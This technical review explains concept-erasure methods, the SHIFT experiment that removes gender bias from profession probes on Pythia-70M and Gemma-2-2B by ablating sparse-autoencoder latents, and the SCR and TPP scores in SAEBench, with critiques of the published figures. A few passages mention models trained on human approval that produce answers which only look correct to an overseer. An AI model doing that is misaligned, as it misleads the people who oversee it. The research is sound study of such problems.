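| Female professor | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both training groups end up at the same point, so a new probe trained on them makes the same prediction for every biography. Its accuracy on the balanced set is therefore 50% for both profession and gender.

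Keeping the old probe is no better. The edit does not move the conflicting groups, because they lie at right angles to the diagonal, so a probe that relied mostly on gender still misclassifies all of them. The probe also can no longer classify the aligned groups, which it used to get right.

INLP reaches the same result in more steps. Its first gender classifier might put more weight on the gender axis, say $w = (0.5, 1)$. The projection then leaves the direction $(1, -0.5)$, along which female nurses and male professors still differ. The next classifier uses that difference to predict gender, so INLP removes this direction too, and nothing is left. The same argument applies to real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, because on the ambiguous set any direction that helps to predict profession helps just as much to predict gender.

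The damage begins well before the correlation is perfect. If half the people are nurses and half are professors, and 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the professors are men, the women's average is $(0.8, 1)$, which is close to the diagonal. If each profession were half women, it would be $(0, 1)$, which is pure gender. Holsteg and colleagues tested this by varying how often gender matched the profession label in samples of the corpus. When they matched 90% of the time, LEACE left 7% of the covariance between the vectors and profession, measured by its squared length. SAL, a similar method that does not adjust for how much the vectors vary in each direction, left 0.1%.

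*Null It Out* had already found the same pattern when predicting the sentiment of tweets, where the unwanted attribute was dialect, which the dataset uses as a stand-in for race. When both dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. With an 80/20 split, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of the lost accuracy had come from using dialect as a shortcut, but 67% is also well below the 76% the classifier reached without that shortcut.

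He and colleagues derive how the loss grows with the correlation. Let $\beta$ be the share of nurses among women minus the share of nurses among men, and suppose that a linear score ranks a random nurse above a random professor of the same gender with probability $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$. Here $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two professions' scores are, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then after erasure the probability of ranking a random female nurse above a random male professor is

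$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

In the 90% example ($\beta = 0.8$), the rate at which a score is right within each gender falls from 95% to 63%. This rate approaches 50%, or chance, as $\beta$ approaches 1. In tests on photographs of faces, the formula's predictions tracked the measured losses.

The obvious remedy is to compare men and women within the same profession. In the two-axis picture, female professors minus male professors gives $(0, 2)$, which lies entirely along the gender axis. Ravfogel and colleagues' refinement of INLP does this, and He and colleagues built a version of LEACE on the same idea. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. The new version recovered most of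 the accuracy that a linear classifier lost under ordinary LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did. But it needs examples of every combination of the two labels (He and colleagues required at least 50 of each in the data used to fit it), and the ambiguous set has only two of the four combinations of profession and gender.

Using the profession labels as well does not help either. Holsteg and colleagues' method, SPLICE, removes the covariance with gender and leaves the covariance with profession unchanged. Their theorem excludes the case in which the two point in the same direction, because no projection can both remove and keep that direction. Choosing a different linear eraser does not solve this, because they also prove that all erasers that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions after an unregularised linear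 classifier is retrained.

A researcher could still fit an eraser on other biographies, for example from occupations with plenty of both men and women, and apply it to the professors and nurses. That might well work, but the researcher would have to know in advance that gender was the problem and have gender labels for the other biographies. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where nobody has such labels.

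## The SHIFT experiment: removing gender by human judgement

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) compensates for what the ambiguous set lacks by using latents that sparse autoencoders have learned from ordinary text, in which men and women do all kinds of work. A person inspects the latents a classifier relies on and ablates those unrelated to the task. Marks and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

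### The case for a perfect correlation

Most methods for removing an unintended signal need labelled examples that break the pattern, but Marks and colleagues argue that such examples are not always available. If every example of one class comes from one hospital and every example of the other from a second, more data from the same hospitals will never separate the disease from the hospital. Training on human approval may pose the same problem.

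Marks and colleagues also argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody meant the classifier to use it, even when it predicts the label perfectly. A method that detects bad signals by finding cases where they fail cannot detect one that never fails in the training data. The researchers therefore made gender a perfect predictor of profession, which is the worst case for such methods.

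It is unclear how often this case comes up in practice. A developer could spend the effort of training sparse autoencoders and reading latents on finding exceptions instead. For nurses and professors, exceptions would be quick to find, since the corpus has more than 53,000 female professors. The experiment makes more sense as a stand-in for problems where people cannot recognise exceptions, such as outputs that look good but are not.

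### Finding the latents that matter

The procedure starts from the linear probe trained on the ambiguous set. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues placed the probe at the next-to-last layer, where it was most accurate on held-out ambiguous biographies. For Gemma-2-2B, many layers did equally well, and they chose layer 22, where the probe did worst on the balanced set.

The probe reads the activations of one layer, but all the earlier layers shape them. Marks and colleagues therefore used SAEs at three points in every layer:

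- the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens;
- the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately;
- the activation vector that leaves the layer.

For Pythia they also trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. The autoencoders up to the probe's layer have about half a million latents in total for Pythia-70M and more than a million for Gemma-2-2B.

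To find out which of them matter, they estimate each latent's indirect effect on the classifier's loss. Let $C(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for the biography $x$, and let $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$. For a latent with activation $a$, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x).$$

The first term is the loss when the latent is set to zero and the rest of the model runs as usual. A positive effect means the loss rises without the latent, so the latent was helping the classifier. On the ambiguous set, a latent for "she" and a latent for "nurse" both help, so the indirect effect does not separate the unintended signal from the intended one. It is used only to cut half a million latents down to a list that a person can read.

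Measuring the effect directly would take a separate run of the model for every latent and every biography. Attribution patching estimates it with much less computation, by finding the slope of the loss with respect to many latents at once and multiplying each slope by the change in activation, from $a$ to 0. It assumes that the loss changes linearly with each activation, which is false when the classifier is confident. Suppose a single latent with an activation of 4 provides the whole score for the right answer, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4})$, or about 0.02. With the latent at zero, the classifier gives both answers equal probability and the loss is 0.69, so the true effect is about 0.67. Attribution patching gives 0.07 because the loss curve is almost flat at 4.

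Marks and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between zero and the actual activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(m; a; x) = \frac{1}{N} \left( \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \Big|_{\alpha a} \right) (0 - a), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}, \quad N = 10.$$

In the example this gives 0.77, which is too high but much closer. Marks and colleagues checked both estimates against the true effects on 30 inputs from a separate grammar task. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did significantly better. Those layers matter for biographies because their latents tend to respond to particular words, which can include pronouns.

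For each latent, they add up its effects over all tokens in a biography, average over the biographies, and keep the latent if this average is large enough, whether positive or negative. This left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. They also estimate how strongly the latents influence one another, which produces the "circuits" of the paper's title, but SHIFT uses only the list of latents.

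### Judging the latents by hand

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reprints the biography of a nurse who has worked her way up through four nursing posts at a burn centre, belongs to several medical associations and is the mother of two. The posts and associations are evidence of her profession, while "she", "her" and "mother" are evidence only of her gender. SHIFT asks a person to make the same distinction between latents.

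For this step Marks and colleagues used Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a latent is most active and the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. The latent for female-related words in biographies of women also made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they ablated it. They kept the one active on "RN" and "nurse". Many of the Pythia latents detected gendered pronouns or names, and a few related to the professions. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant to the task.

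The latents that most affect this classifier are unusually easy to interpret. Raters gave the thirty with the largest effect on the biography task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random Pythia latents and 36.0 for the thirty most influential neurons.

On Gemma, human judgement spared only three of the listed latents from ablation. Marks and colleagues do not report the result of ablating the whole list without inspection and retraining the probe. If that result were about the same as with inspection, human judgement would have contributed little to the success on this model, which would instead be due to the ranking that produced the list.

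Marks and colleagues neither judged nor ablated some Gemma latents because nobody could interpret them. These latents are active almost only on a marker that precedes every text, and they can have large effects. Skipping them was probably harmless as far as gender is concerned, because Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the marker are the same for every biography.

### Ablating and retraining

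The later layers compute new activations with the irrelevant latents held at zero, and the old probe classifies these activations. Marks and colleagues call this result SHIFT. They optionally train a new linear probe on the ablated model's activations, using the same ambiguous set. The language model gets no further training.

Retraining might seem to invite the bias back, since gender still predicts every label. The toy example with one profession coordinate and one gender coordinate shows why it need not return. Let the profession coordinate be $\pm 1$ as before, and let the gender coordinate be $\pm\gamma$. If training starts from zero weights and uses plain gradient descent, the two weights grow in the ratio $1 : \gamma$, and their contributions to the score are in the ratio $1 : \gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 3$, gender counts nine times as much as profession, and the probe gets every female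 professor and male nurse wrong. If ablation reduces $\gamma$ to 0.3, gender counts for 9% as much as profession, and the retrained probe gets all of them right. (Marks and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. This would bring the ratio of contributions closer to $1 : \gamma$, but the tipping point is still $\gamma = 1$.)

Ablation therefore only has to leave gender weaker than profession, even if some trace of gender remains. A linear probe trained for a short time will then mostly follow profession.

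### What Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with

One comparison, concept bottleneck probing (CBP), also avoids gender labels and needs no SAE. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for classifying medical images. It forces the probe to base its decision on a short list of concepts that a person has chosen in advance:

1. Choose 20 keywords for the task, ten about nursing (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten about academia (such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "grant").
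2. Run each keyword through the language model, take the activation vector at its last token, and subtract the average of the 20 vectors. This gives the concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{20}$. Without the subtraction they are all very similar to one another.
3. Describe each biography by 20 numbers, the cosine similarities between its vector $x$ and the concept vectors:
$$z_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\|x\| \, \|c_i\|}.$$
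4. Train a linear probe on these 20 numbers, using the ambiguous set.

None of the keywords is about gender, but gender can still affect the scores. If the model represents "nurse" as a somewhat female word, a woman's biography will score higher on it.

Two other comparisons, called "skylines", use the balanced set, which SHIFT may not use, to show what an informed choice of units would achieve. The latent skyline starts from the same list of 67 or 46 latents and zeroes the 55 or 43 that contribute most to gender accuracy. The neuron skyline picks 55 or 43 neurons in the same way and sets them to their average values. Marks and colleagues had meant to run SHIFT on neurons, with a person judging each one, but gave up because they could interpret almost none. One neuron, for example, seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word with capital letters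 or digits.

The random baseline ablates the same number of randomly chosen latents, and the oracle is the probe trained on balanced data.

### Results

All figures in the tables are percentages on the balanced set. The last two columns follow from profession and gender accuracy by the identity for balanced sets.

**Pythia-70M**

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned ($a$) | Conflicting ($c$) |
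|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Latent skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
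| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

**Gemma-2-2B**

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned ($a$) | Conflicting ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Random latents | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 | 99.6 | 35.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
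| Neuron skyline | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 | 99.4 | 30.8 |
| Latent skyline | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| Oracle | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

(For Gemma with retraining, the worst group is slightly above the calculated average of the conflicting groups, which is impossible if the four groups are exactly equal in size. They were probably a little uneven.)

On Pythia, ablating 55 latents raised accuracy on the conflicting groups from 24.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy on the aligned groups fell by about seven points, but the original probe had reached 99.3% there by using the gender shortcut. The oracle, for which gender is not a useful cue, classifies only 92.4% of the same people correctly. Retraining then added almost seven points on the conflicting groups and brought profession accuracy to the oracle's level.

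On their project page, Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT achieves the same performance as training on a balanced dataset. That is right for overall accuracy, but a slight gender bias remains. The retrained Pythia probe does four points better on the aligned groups than on the conflicting ones, and the retrained Gemma probe about five, while the oracle's gap is about one point on either model. On Pythia, accuracy on the worst group is also about three points below the oracle's. The corpus has so few male nurses that this difference could be chance, and the published table gives no ranges.

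On Gemma, gender accuracy after ablation was 51.5%, but the probe became much worse at recognising professions. Its accuracy on the aligned groups fell from 99.6% to 77.5%. Its accuracy on the worst group was 50.0%. The conflicting groups averaged 74.5%, so the other conflicting group must have been at about 99%.

Such a large difference between female professors and male nurses suggests that the probe had started to favour one profession for everyone. This would be expected if the 43 latents had mostly pushed the score in one direction. The probe adds a constant to its score, and because that constant was fitted while the latents were still active, it is wrong once they are removed. Retraining fits a new constant and new weights, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on the aligned groups and 18 on the conflicting ones. On this reading, ablation removed the probe's reliance on gender, and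 retraining repaired the damage that ablation had caused.

On Gemma, concept bottleneck probing reached a profession accuracy of 90.2%, against 76.0% for SHIFT without retraining. But concept bottleneck probing trains its probe after the bottleneck is in place, so SHIFT with retraining is the closer comparison, and it leads by ten points on Pythia and five on Gemma. In the worst group, it leads by 21 points on Pythia and six on Gemma. Concept bottleneck probing uses a list of 20 words that took a few minutes to write, and on Gemma, the larger model, it removed most of the gender bias.

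Marks and colleagues conclude from the latent skyline that a person picks the best or nearly the best latents. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because any two selections of 43 latents from a list of 46 share at least 40, so a person's choice could hardly have differed much from the skyline's. On Gemma, the skyline was still almost five points more accurate.

Other methods can also beat the skyline, because it ranks latents one at a time by their effect on gender accuracy, which does not guarantee the best combination. On Pythia, its worst-group accuracy is 62.9%, 13 points below that of SHIFT, but this figure is doubtful. The skyline's profession and gender accuracies imply an average of 84.2% on the conflicting groups, so if one of these groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 105%. If the 62.9% belonged to an aligned group, the discrepancy would be even larger.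 Slightly uneven groups could not explain this, so at least one of the three published numbers is probably wrong.

The neuron skyline failed, and on Gemma it left the probe less accurate than before. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in recognising gender are also useful for recognising professions. The number of neurons ablated may matter as much. In the same paper's experiments on English grammar, 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. For Gemma the numbers were 500 latents and 50,000 neurons. Ablating 43 neurons is a small change by comparison, so the result is weak evidence of what ablating several thousand would do.

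The random baseline is easy to beat because most latents are zero on any given token, so zeroing a random one usually changes nothing. Ablating random latents from among those active on biographies would have been a stricter control.

### Where gender labels entered the experiment

Marks and colleagues stress that they used no labelled data beyond the ambiguous set and no additional unlabelled biographies. But setting up the experiment required the corpus's gender labels, which they used at four points.

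The experiment needed gender labels to pick out the male professors and female nurses for the ambiguous set. This made the task harder, because it removed the examples of female professors and male nurses that would have helped. The experiment also needed the labels to build the balanced set and score the results, as any test must. The skylines and the oracle use the balanced set too, but only for comparison. None of these uses gives SHIFT an advantage.

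Marks and colleagues made an exception to their own rule when they chose layer 22 for the Gemma probe, and this choice is less clear-cut. It did not help SHIFT reach the oracle's accuracy, but it made the starting point worse and so the improvement larger. A developer without a balanced set could not have made this choice in a real application.

The annotators' prior knowledge matters more than any of these. Marks and colleagues judged the latents themselves after building a dataset around gender, so they knew which signal to look for. This can hardly have made a difference for a latent that responds to "she", since anyone asked to tell nurses from professors would call it irrelevant. It could matter for latents with a less obvious meaning, such as one that is active on passages about caring for children. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators may label latents differently.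 The interpretability raters had no such stake in the result, but they only described latents and rated how clear they were, and did not judge which ones a classifier of professions should use. It would be easy to give the 67 latents to people who know only the task and see whether they pick the same 55.

The unlabelled text used to interpret the latents also helps. A latent that is active on "she" in a thousand unrelated passages is clearly about women. If the annotators could see only the ambiguous set, they could not rule out that the latent responds to "she" only when the woman is a nurse. SHIFT uses a large body of general text, in which gender and profession vary separately, and a person who already understands both concepts in place of labelled exceptions.

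In the introduction to the first version of the paper, from 2024, Marks and colleagues wrote that SHIFT works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". In the published version they changed the introduction to refer to signals that no data isolate, but kept the older claim further on. Samuel Marks, the first author, took a narrower position in a 2025 comment. He wrote that he was not sure interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation, and that the impressive part is removing a known one without labelled data that isolate gender. The concept bottleneck was the only other technique he knew of that could do this.

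Later evidence supports his caution about discovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAEs at first seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. The narrower claim still holds even though the set-up used gender labels. The retrained probes' training data included no female professors or male nurses, yet the probes classified more than 90% of them correctly.

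### One pair of occupations and one signal

The experiment shows that SHIFT can work. On both models, ablation removed enough gender information that the retrained probe did not learn the shortcut again. The Gemma result adds some assurance that this success is not specific to Pythia-70M and the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for it, since for Gemma they used SAEs that Google had released.

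Both models were tested on the same two occupations and the same unintended signal, though, and these choices make the test easier. Nurses and professors do very different work, so plenty of evidence about profession remains after gender is removed. Architects and interior designers would be harder to tell apart. Gender is also unusually easy to spot, because the pronouns have latents that a person can recognise at a glance. *SHIFT relies on token-level features* found that ablating only the ten latents at Pythia's embedding layer achieved most of the improvement.

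SHIFT also depends on the unintended signal having separate latents. If one latent responded to both nursing and femininity, the annotator would have to either keep it and leave some of the bias, or remove it and lose some information useful for the task. Marks and colleagues also list whatever the SAEs fail to capture as a limitation of the method.

Annotators could tell a latent for "she" from a latent for "nurse", but the problem that motivated the worst-case setting is harder on all of these counts. To stop a model from producing answers that merely look correct, an annotator would have to distinguish a latent for "correct" from a latent for "an overseer would think this correct". The two would be active on almost the same passages, differing only where an overseer would misjudge the answer, and the annotator is liable to make the same mistakes.

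## From one experiment to a benchmark score in SAEBench

To run SHIFT, Marks and colleagues had to inspect 67 latents for one model and 46 for the other. That would be impractical for the hundreds of SAEs that researchers who design them want to compare. These researchers also lack a good measure of SAE quality. Since nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model, they have mostly judged SAEs by how few latents are active at a time and how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. An SAE can do well on both while its latents mean little to a person.

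In November 2024 Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SHIFT, turned the experiment into a measure of SAE quality called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). Zeroing an SAE's gender latents should remove a biased probe's reliance on gender if the SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, but if its latents mix the two, zeroing them should also make the probe worse at recognising professions. They kept the task fixed, automated the choice of latents, and compared how well the method worked with different SAEs.

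Marks and colleagues asked whether a person could remove an unwanted signal without any labels that isolate it, whereas SCR measures how cleanly an SAE separates two signals that researchers have already labelled.

### Choosing latents without a person

Marks and colleagues used SAEs at many points in the model and had to estimate how much each latent mattered. Karvonen and colleagues use a single SAE at the layer the probe reads, so they can calculate each latent's contribution exactly. For latent $j$, the attribution score is

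$$I_j = (w \cdot d_j)\,(\bar h_j^{+} - \bar h_j^{-}),$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights, $d_j$ is the latent's direction, and $\bar h_j^{+}$ and $\bar h_j^{-}$ are its average activations on texts with and without the concept. Zeroing a latent changes the probe's score by $-h_j(w \cdot d_j)$, so $I_j$ is the part of the gap between the two classes' average scores that comes from this latent.

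The subtraction filters out latents that are active on everything. Suppose a latent for "she" has $w \cdot d_j = 0.5$ and an average activation of 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's. Its attribution score is 0.9. A latent for commas might have $w \cdot d_j = 1.5$ and averages of 3.0 and 2.95. It adds far more to the probe's average score for both classes, but its attribution score is only 0.075 because it hardly helps to tell them apart.

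The procedure then ranks the latents by the absolute value of this score and ablates the top $N$. No $N$ is obviously right. Karvonen and colleagues raised it until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant, and found that larger models needed a larger $N$. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark that distinguishes between SAEs, but it means a benchmark score has little meaning without its $N$.

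For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, a setup with 16 SAEs, similar to that of Marks and colleagues, raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. A single TopK SAE, a newer type that keeps only the most active latents for each token, was enough to raise it to 90%.

Karvonen and colleagues tried two replacements for the human annotator. In the one closer to SHIFT, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges which of the latents with the highest attribution to the biased probe are related to the intended signal. For each latent, the model is given the five passages on which the latent is most active and the five words it promotes most, and rates how related the latent is to each concept from 0 to 4. The model often gave a 0 to related latents, so they counted any rating of 1 or more as a relation. If the model misses a relation, the procedure may ablate a latent that the probe needs to recognise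 professions.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the ratings differed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If the judge and the person each rated half of the latents as related, they agreed on 72% and 79% of them, respectively. Agreement on new latents could be lower because the researchers had revised the prompt to fix disagreements.

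The other replacement, which needs no judge, trains a second probe to predict gender and ablates the latents with the highest attribution to that probe. The training data must include female professors and male nurses, because a gender probe trained on the ambiguous set would be the same as the biased probe. This method is close to the latent skyline, which Marks and colleagues had used only for comparison.

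SCR scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues left the judge out of *SAEBench* to avoid its cost and possible biases. But the SAEs ranged from good to poor, and even two rough measures will usually agree on which of two very different SAEs is better. The correlation doesn't show that the two scores would agree on two similar SAEs.

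### The normalised score

A raw accuracy after ablation is hard to compare across occupations and models, so Karvonen and colleagues express it as a share of the possible improvement:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended signal. A score of 0 means that ablation did not help, and 1 means that it raised the probe's accuracy to the oracle's.

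The formula also works on the results of the original SHIFT experiment, although Marks and colleagues did not use it. On Pythia-70M the biased probe started at 61.9% and the oracle reached 93.0%, so there were 31.1 points to gain. SHIFT gained 26.6 of them, which gives a score of 0.86. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 0.00 | −0.01 |
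| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Latent skyline | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that SCR does not retrain the probe after ablation. In the Gemma column, the same ablation scores 0.30 without retraining and 1.00 with it, probably because the old probe's constant no longer fitted. A low SCR score can therefore mean that the SAE mixes gender with profession, or only that ablation has pushed the probe's scores for everyone towards one profession.

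The score is also based on average accuracy, so it does not show that the probe used for the 0.30 result on Gemma classified only half of its worst group correctly.

The denominator needs to be large. With a starting accuracy of 62% and an oracle at 93%, one point of accuracy changes the score by 0.03. If the probe started at 90%, one point would change it by 0.33, and sampling noise would hide any difference between SAEs. So the test works only if the probe starts out far less accurate than the oracle, which was often not the case on Gemma-2-2B.

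### Removing profession to recover gender

Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task for Gemma-2-2B because their probes on that model relied mainly on profession, leaving little gender bias to remove. They ablated the profession latents and tested whether the probe got better at telling men from women. The table gives their best result with any SAE. The last column, calculated from the others using the identity for balanced sets, gives the share of people in the conflicting groups whose profession the probe predicts correctly.

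| Model | Occupations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy, conflicting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | professor, nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% | 45% → 89% |
| Pythia-70M | architect, journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% | 27% → 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | professor, nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% | 72% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | architect, journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% | 61% → 11% |

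On Gemma, a successful ablation turns a fairly good classifier of professions into a classifier of gender. For architects and journalists, the edited probe follows gender in about nine out of ten cases where gender and profession conflict. This would be a serious failure if the aim were to remove gender bias, but it earns a high score in the reversed test.

The reversed test still measures something useful about an SAE. If gender and profession have separate latents, a researcher should be able to remove either one and leave the other intact. But the test gives little evidence about whether the SAE would help someone who wants a fair classifier of professions, because it requires finding latents for nursing and architecture, not for "she" or "husband".

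According to Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, SAEBench determines which ablation to score by comparing the biased probe's profession and gender accuracies before any ablation. If profession accuracy is lower, the score comes from ablating gender latents to recover profession. Otherwise it comes from ablating profession latents to recover gender.

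This rule always leaves room for improvement, because the two accuracies add up to at most 150% on a balanced set, so the lower one is never above 75%. But the direction of the test can depend on small details. Pythia's probe for professors and nurses had a profession accuracy of 72% and a gender accuracy of 77%, and a slightly different training run could have reversed the order. On Gemma, the probe in the table would lead to the reversed test, but the probe that Marks and colleagues trained at layer 22, which relied on gender, would lead to the original test.

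Equal gains also produce different scores in the two directions. For professors and nurses, the best ablation gained 19 points on both models. On Pythia, with the 93% oracle that Marks and colleagues measured, the score is $19/21$, or about 0.90. The oracle for the reversed test is probably higher, because gender is easier to predict from these texts than profession. If it were 98%, the same 19 points on Gemma would give $19/34$, or 0.56.

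Karvonen and colleagues also screened the occupation pairs. In 2024 they used professor and nurse, and architect and journalist, because the biased probes for these pairs reached at least 60% accuracy on both gender and profession. They explain that a probe with 50% accuracy on one signal and 95% on the other has hardly learned the weaker signal, so ablating the stronger one leaves the probe with no other signal to use. In the toy example, where the probe's score is $\alpha p + \beta g$, this corresponds to $\alpha$ being close to zero. The screening makes sense for comparing SAEs, but it excludes the most biased probes, which would be the hardest to repair without retraining.

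### How SAEBench uses SCR

*SAEBench* is a suite of eight measures of SAE quality, which the same group released in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Their version of SCR differs in several ways from the one of 2024:

| | 2024 experiments | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the biographies | professor and nurse; architect and journalist | the same two, plus surgeon and psychologist; attorney and teacher |
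| Choice of latents | language-model judge, or gender probe | gender probe (or profession probe, when reversed) |
| Latents ablated | 50 in the main results | 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, with 20 as the headline |
| Gemma-2-2B layer | 19 | 12 |
| Smaller model | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
| Passes through the probe's training data | 5 | 20 |

The probes use up to 128 tokens of each text. They are trained on 4,000 texts in batches of 16, with a small penalty on large weights, and tested on 1,000 texts. The other half of the score comes from four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the unintended signal. After the initial setup, the test takes about six minutes per SAE.

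Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 latents for the headline score because a person could inspect that many. No person inspects them in the benchmark, so 20 is only an estimate of what a person could inspect, and Marks and colleagues had inspected more than twice as many. The ranking of SAE types was similar between 5 and 50 latents but did not hold at 500.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on SCR even though their reconstruction was mediocre. This is the main result. The basic ReLU design scored worst. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka lead at 30 to 40% on the clearest measures, including SCR. Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages its latents to represent broad concepts, and the larger ones add detail.

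For most other types, SCR fell as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000. Google's ready-made SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which go up to a million latents, showed the same decline. The usual explanation is that a larger SAE splits a concept into finer pieces. If a small SAE represents gender with 15 latents and a large one with 60, ablating 20 latents removes all of it from the small SAE and a third of it from the large one.

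This could be an effect of the fixed number of latents, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 500 ablated latents. They report that SAEs without a nested structure still got worse with size, and conclude that the larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well. However, the caption of the same comparison lists ReLU SAEs, which have no nested structure, as improving alongside Matryoshka SAEs. Training may also contribute to the decline, because every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens and a larger one may need more.

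On Pythia-160M the Matryoshka advantage disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a small model does not represent professions and demographic attributes well enough for the test to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma. The reversal may also explain the result, though they do not discuss it. If probes relied on gender in Pythia and on profession in Gemma, as in 2024, SCR would have measured the removal of gender in Pythia and of profession in Gemma. A nested dictionary should help most with broad concepts that have many subtopics, such as professions. *SAEBench* does not give the probes' starting accuracies, so readers can't check which direction it used for each pair.

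### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs two labels per text, and few datasets have them, so Karvonen and colleagues also designed Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which works on any text dataset labeled with several classes. For each class, such as accountant, TPP trains a probe to tell that class from the rest. It then ablates the latents that contribute most to one class's probe and tests all the probes. If the latents are well separated, only that class's probe should get worse.

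Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the latents for class $i$. *SAEBench* defines the score as

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j).$$

The signs in this formula are reversed. Suppose every probe starts at 95%, ablating a class's own latents lowers its probe to 75%, and ablating another class's latents lowers it to 94%. The formula gives $-0.20 - (-0.01) = -0.19$, although this is a good result and higher scores are supposed to be better. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* describes the score in words as the average drop in accuracy of the targeted probes minus the average drop of the others, which gives 0.19. *SAEBench* uses the mean where the 2024 paper used the maximum, which meant a single occupation could decide the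 score.

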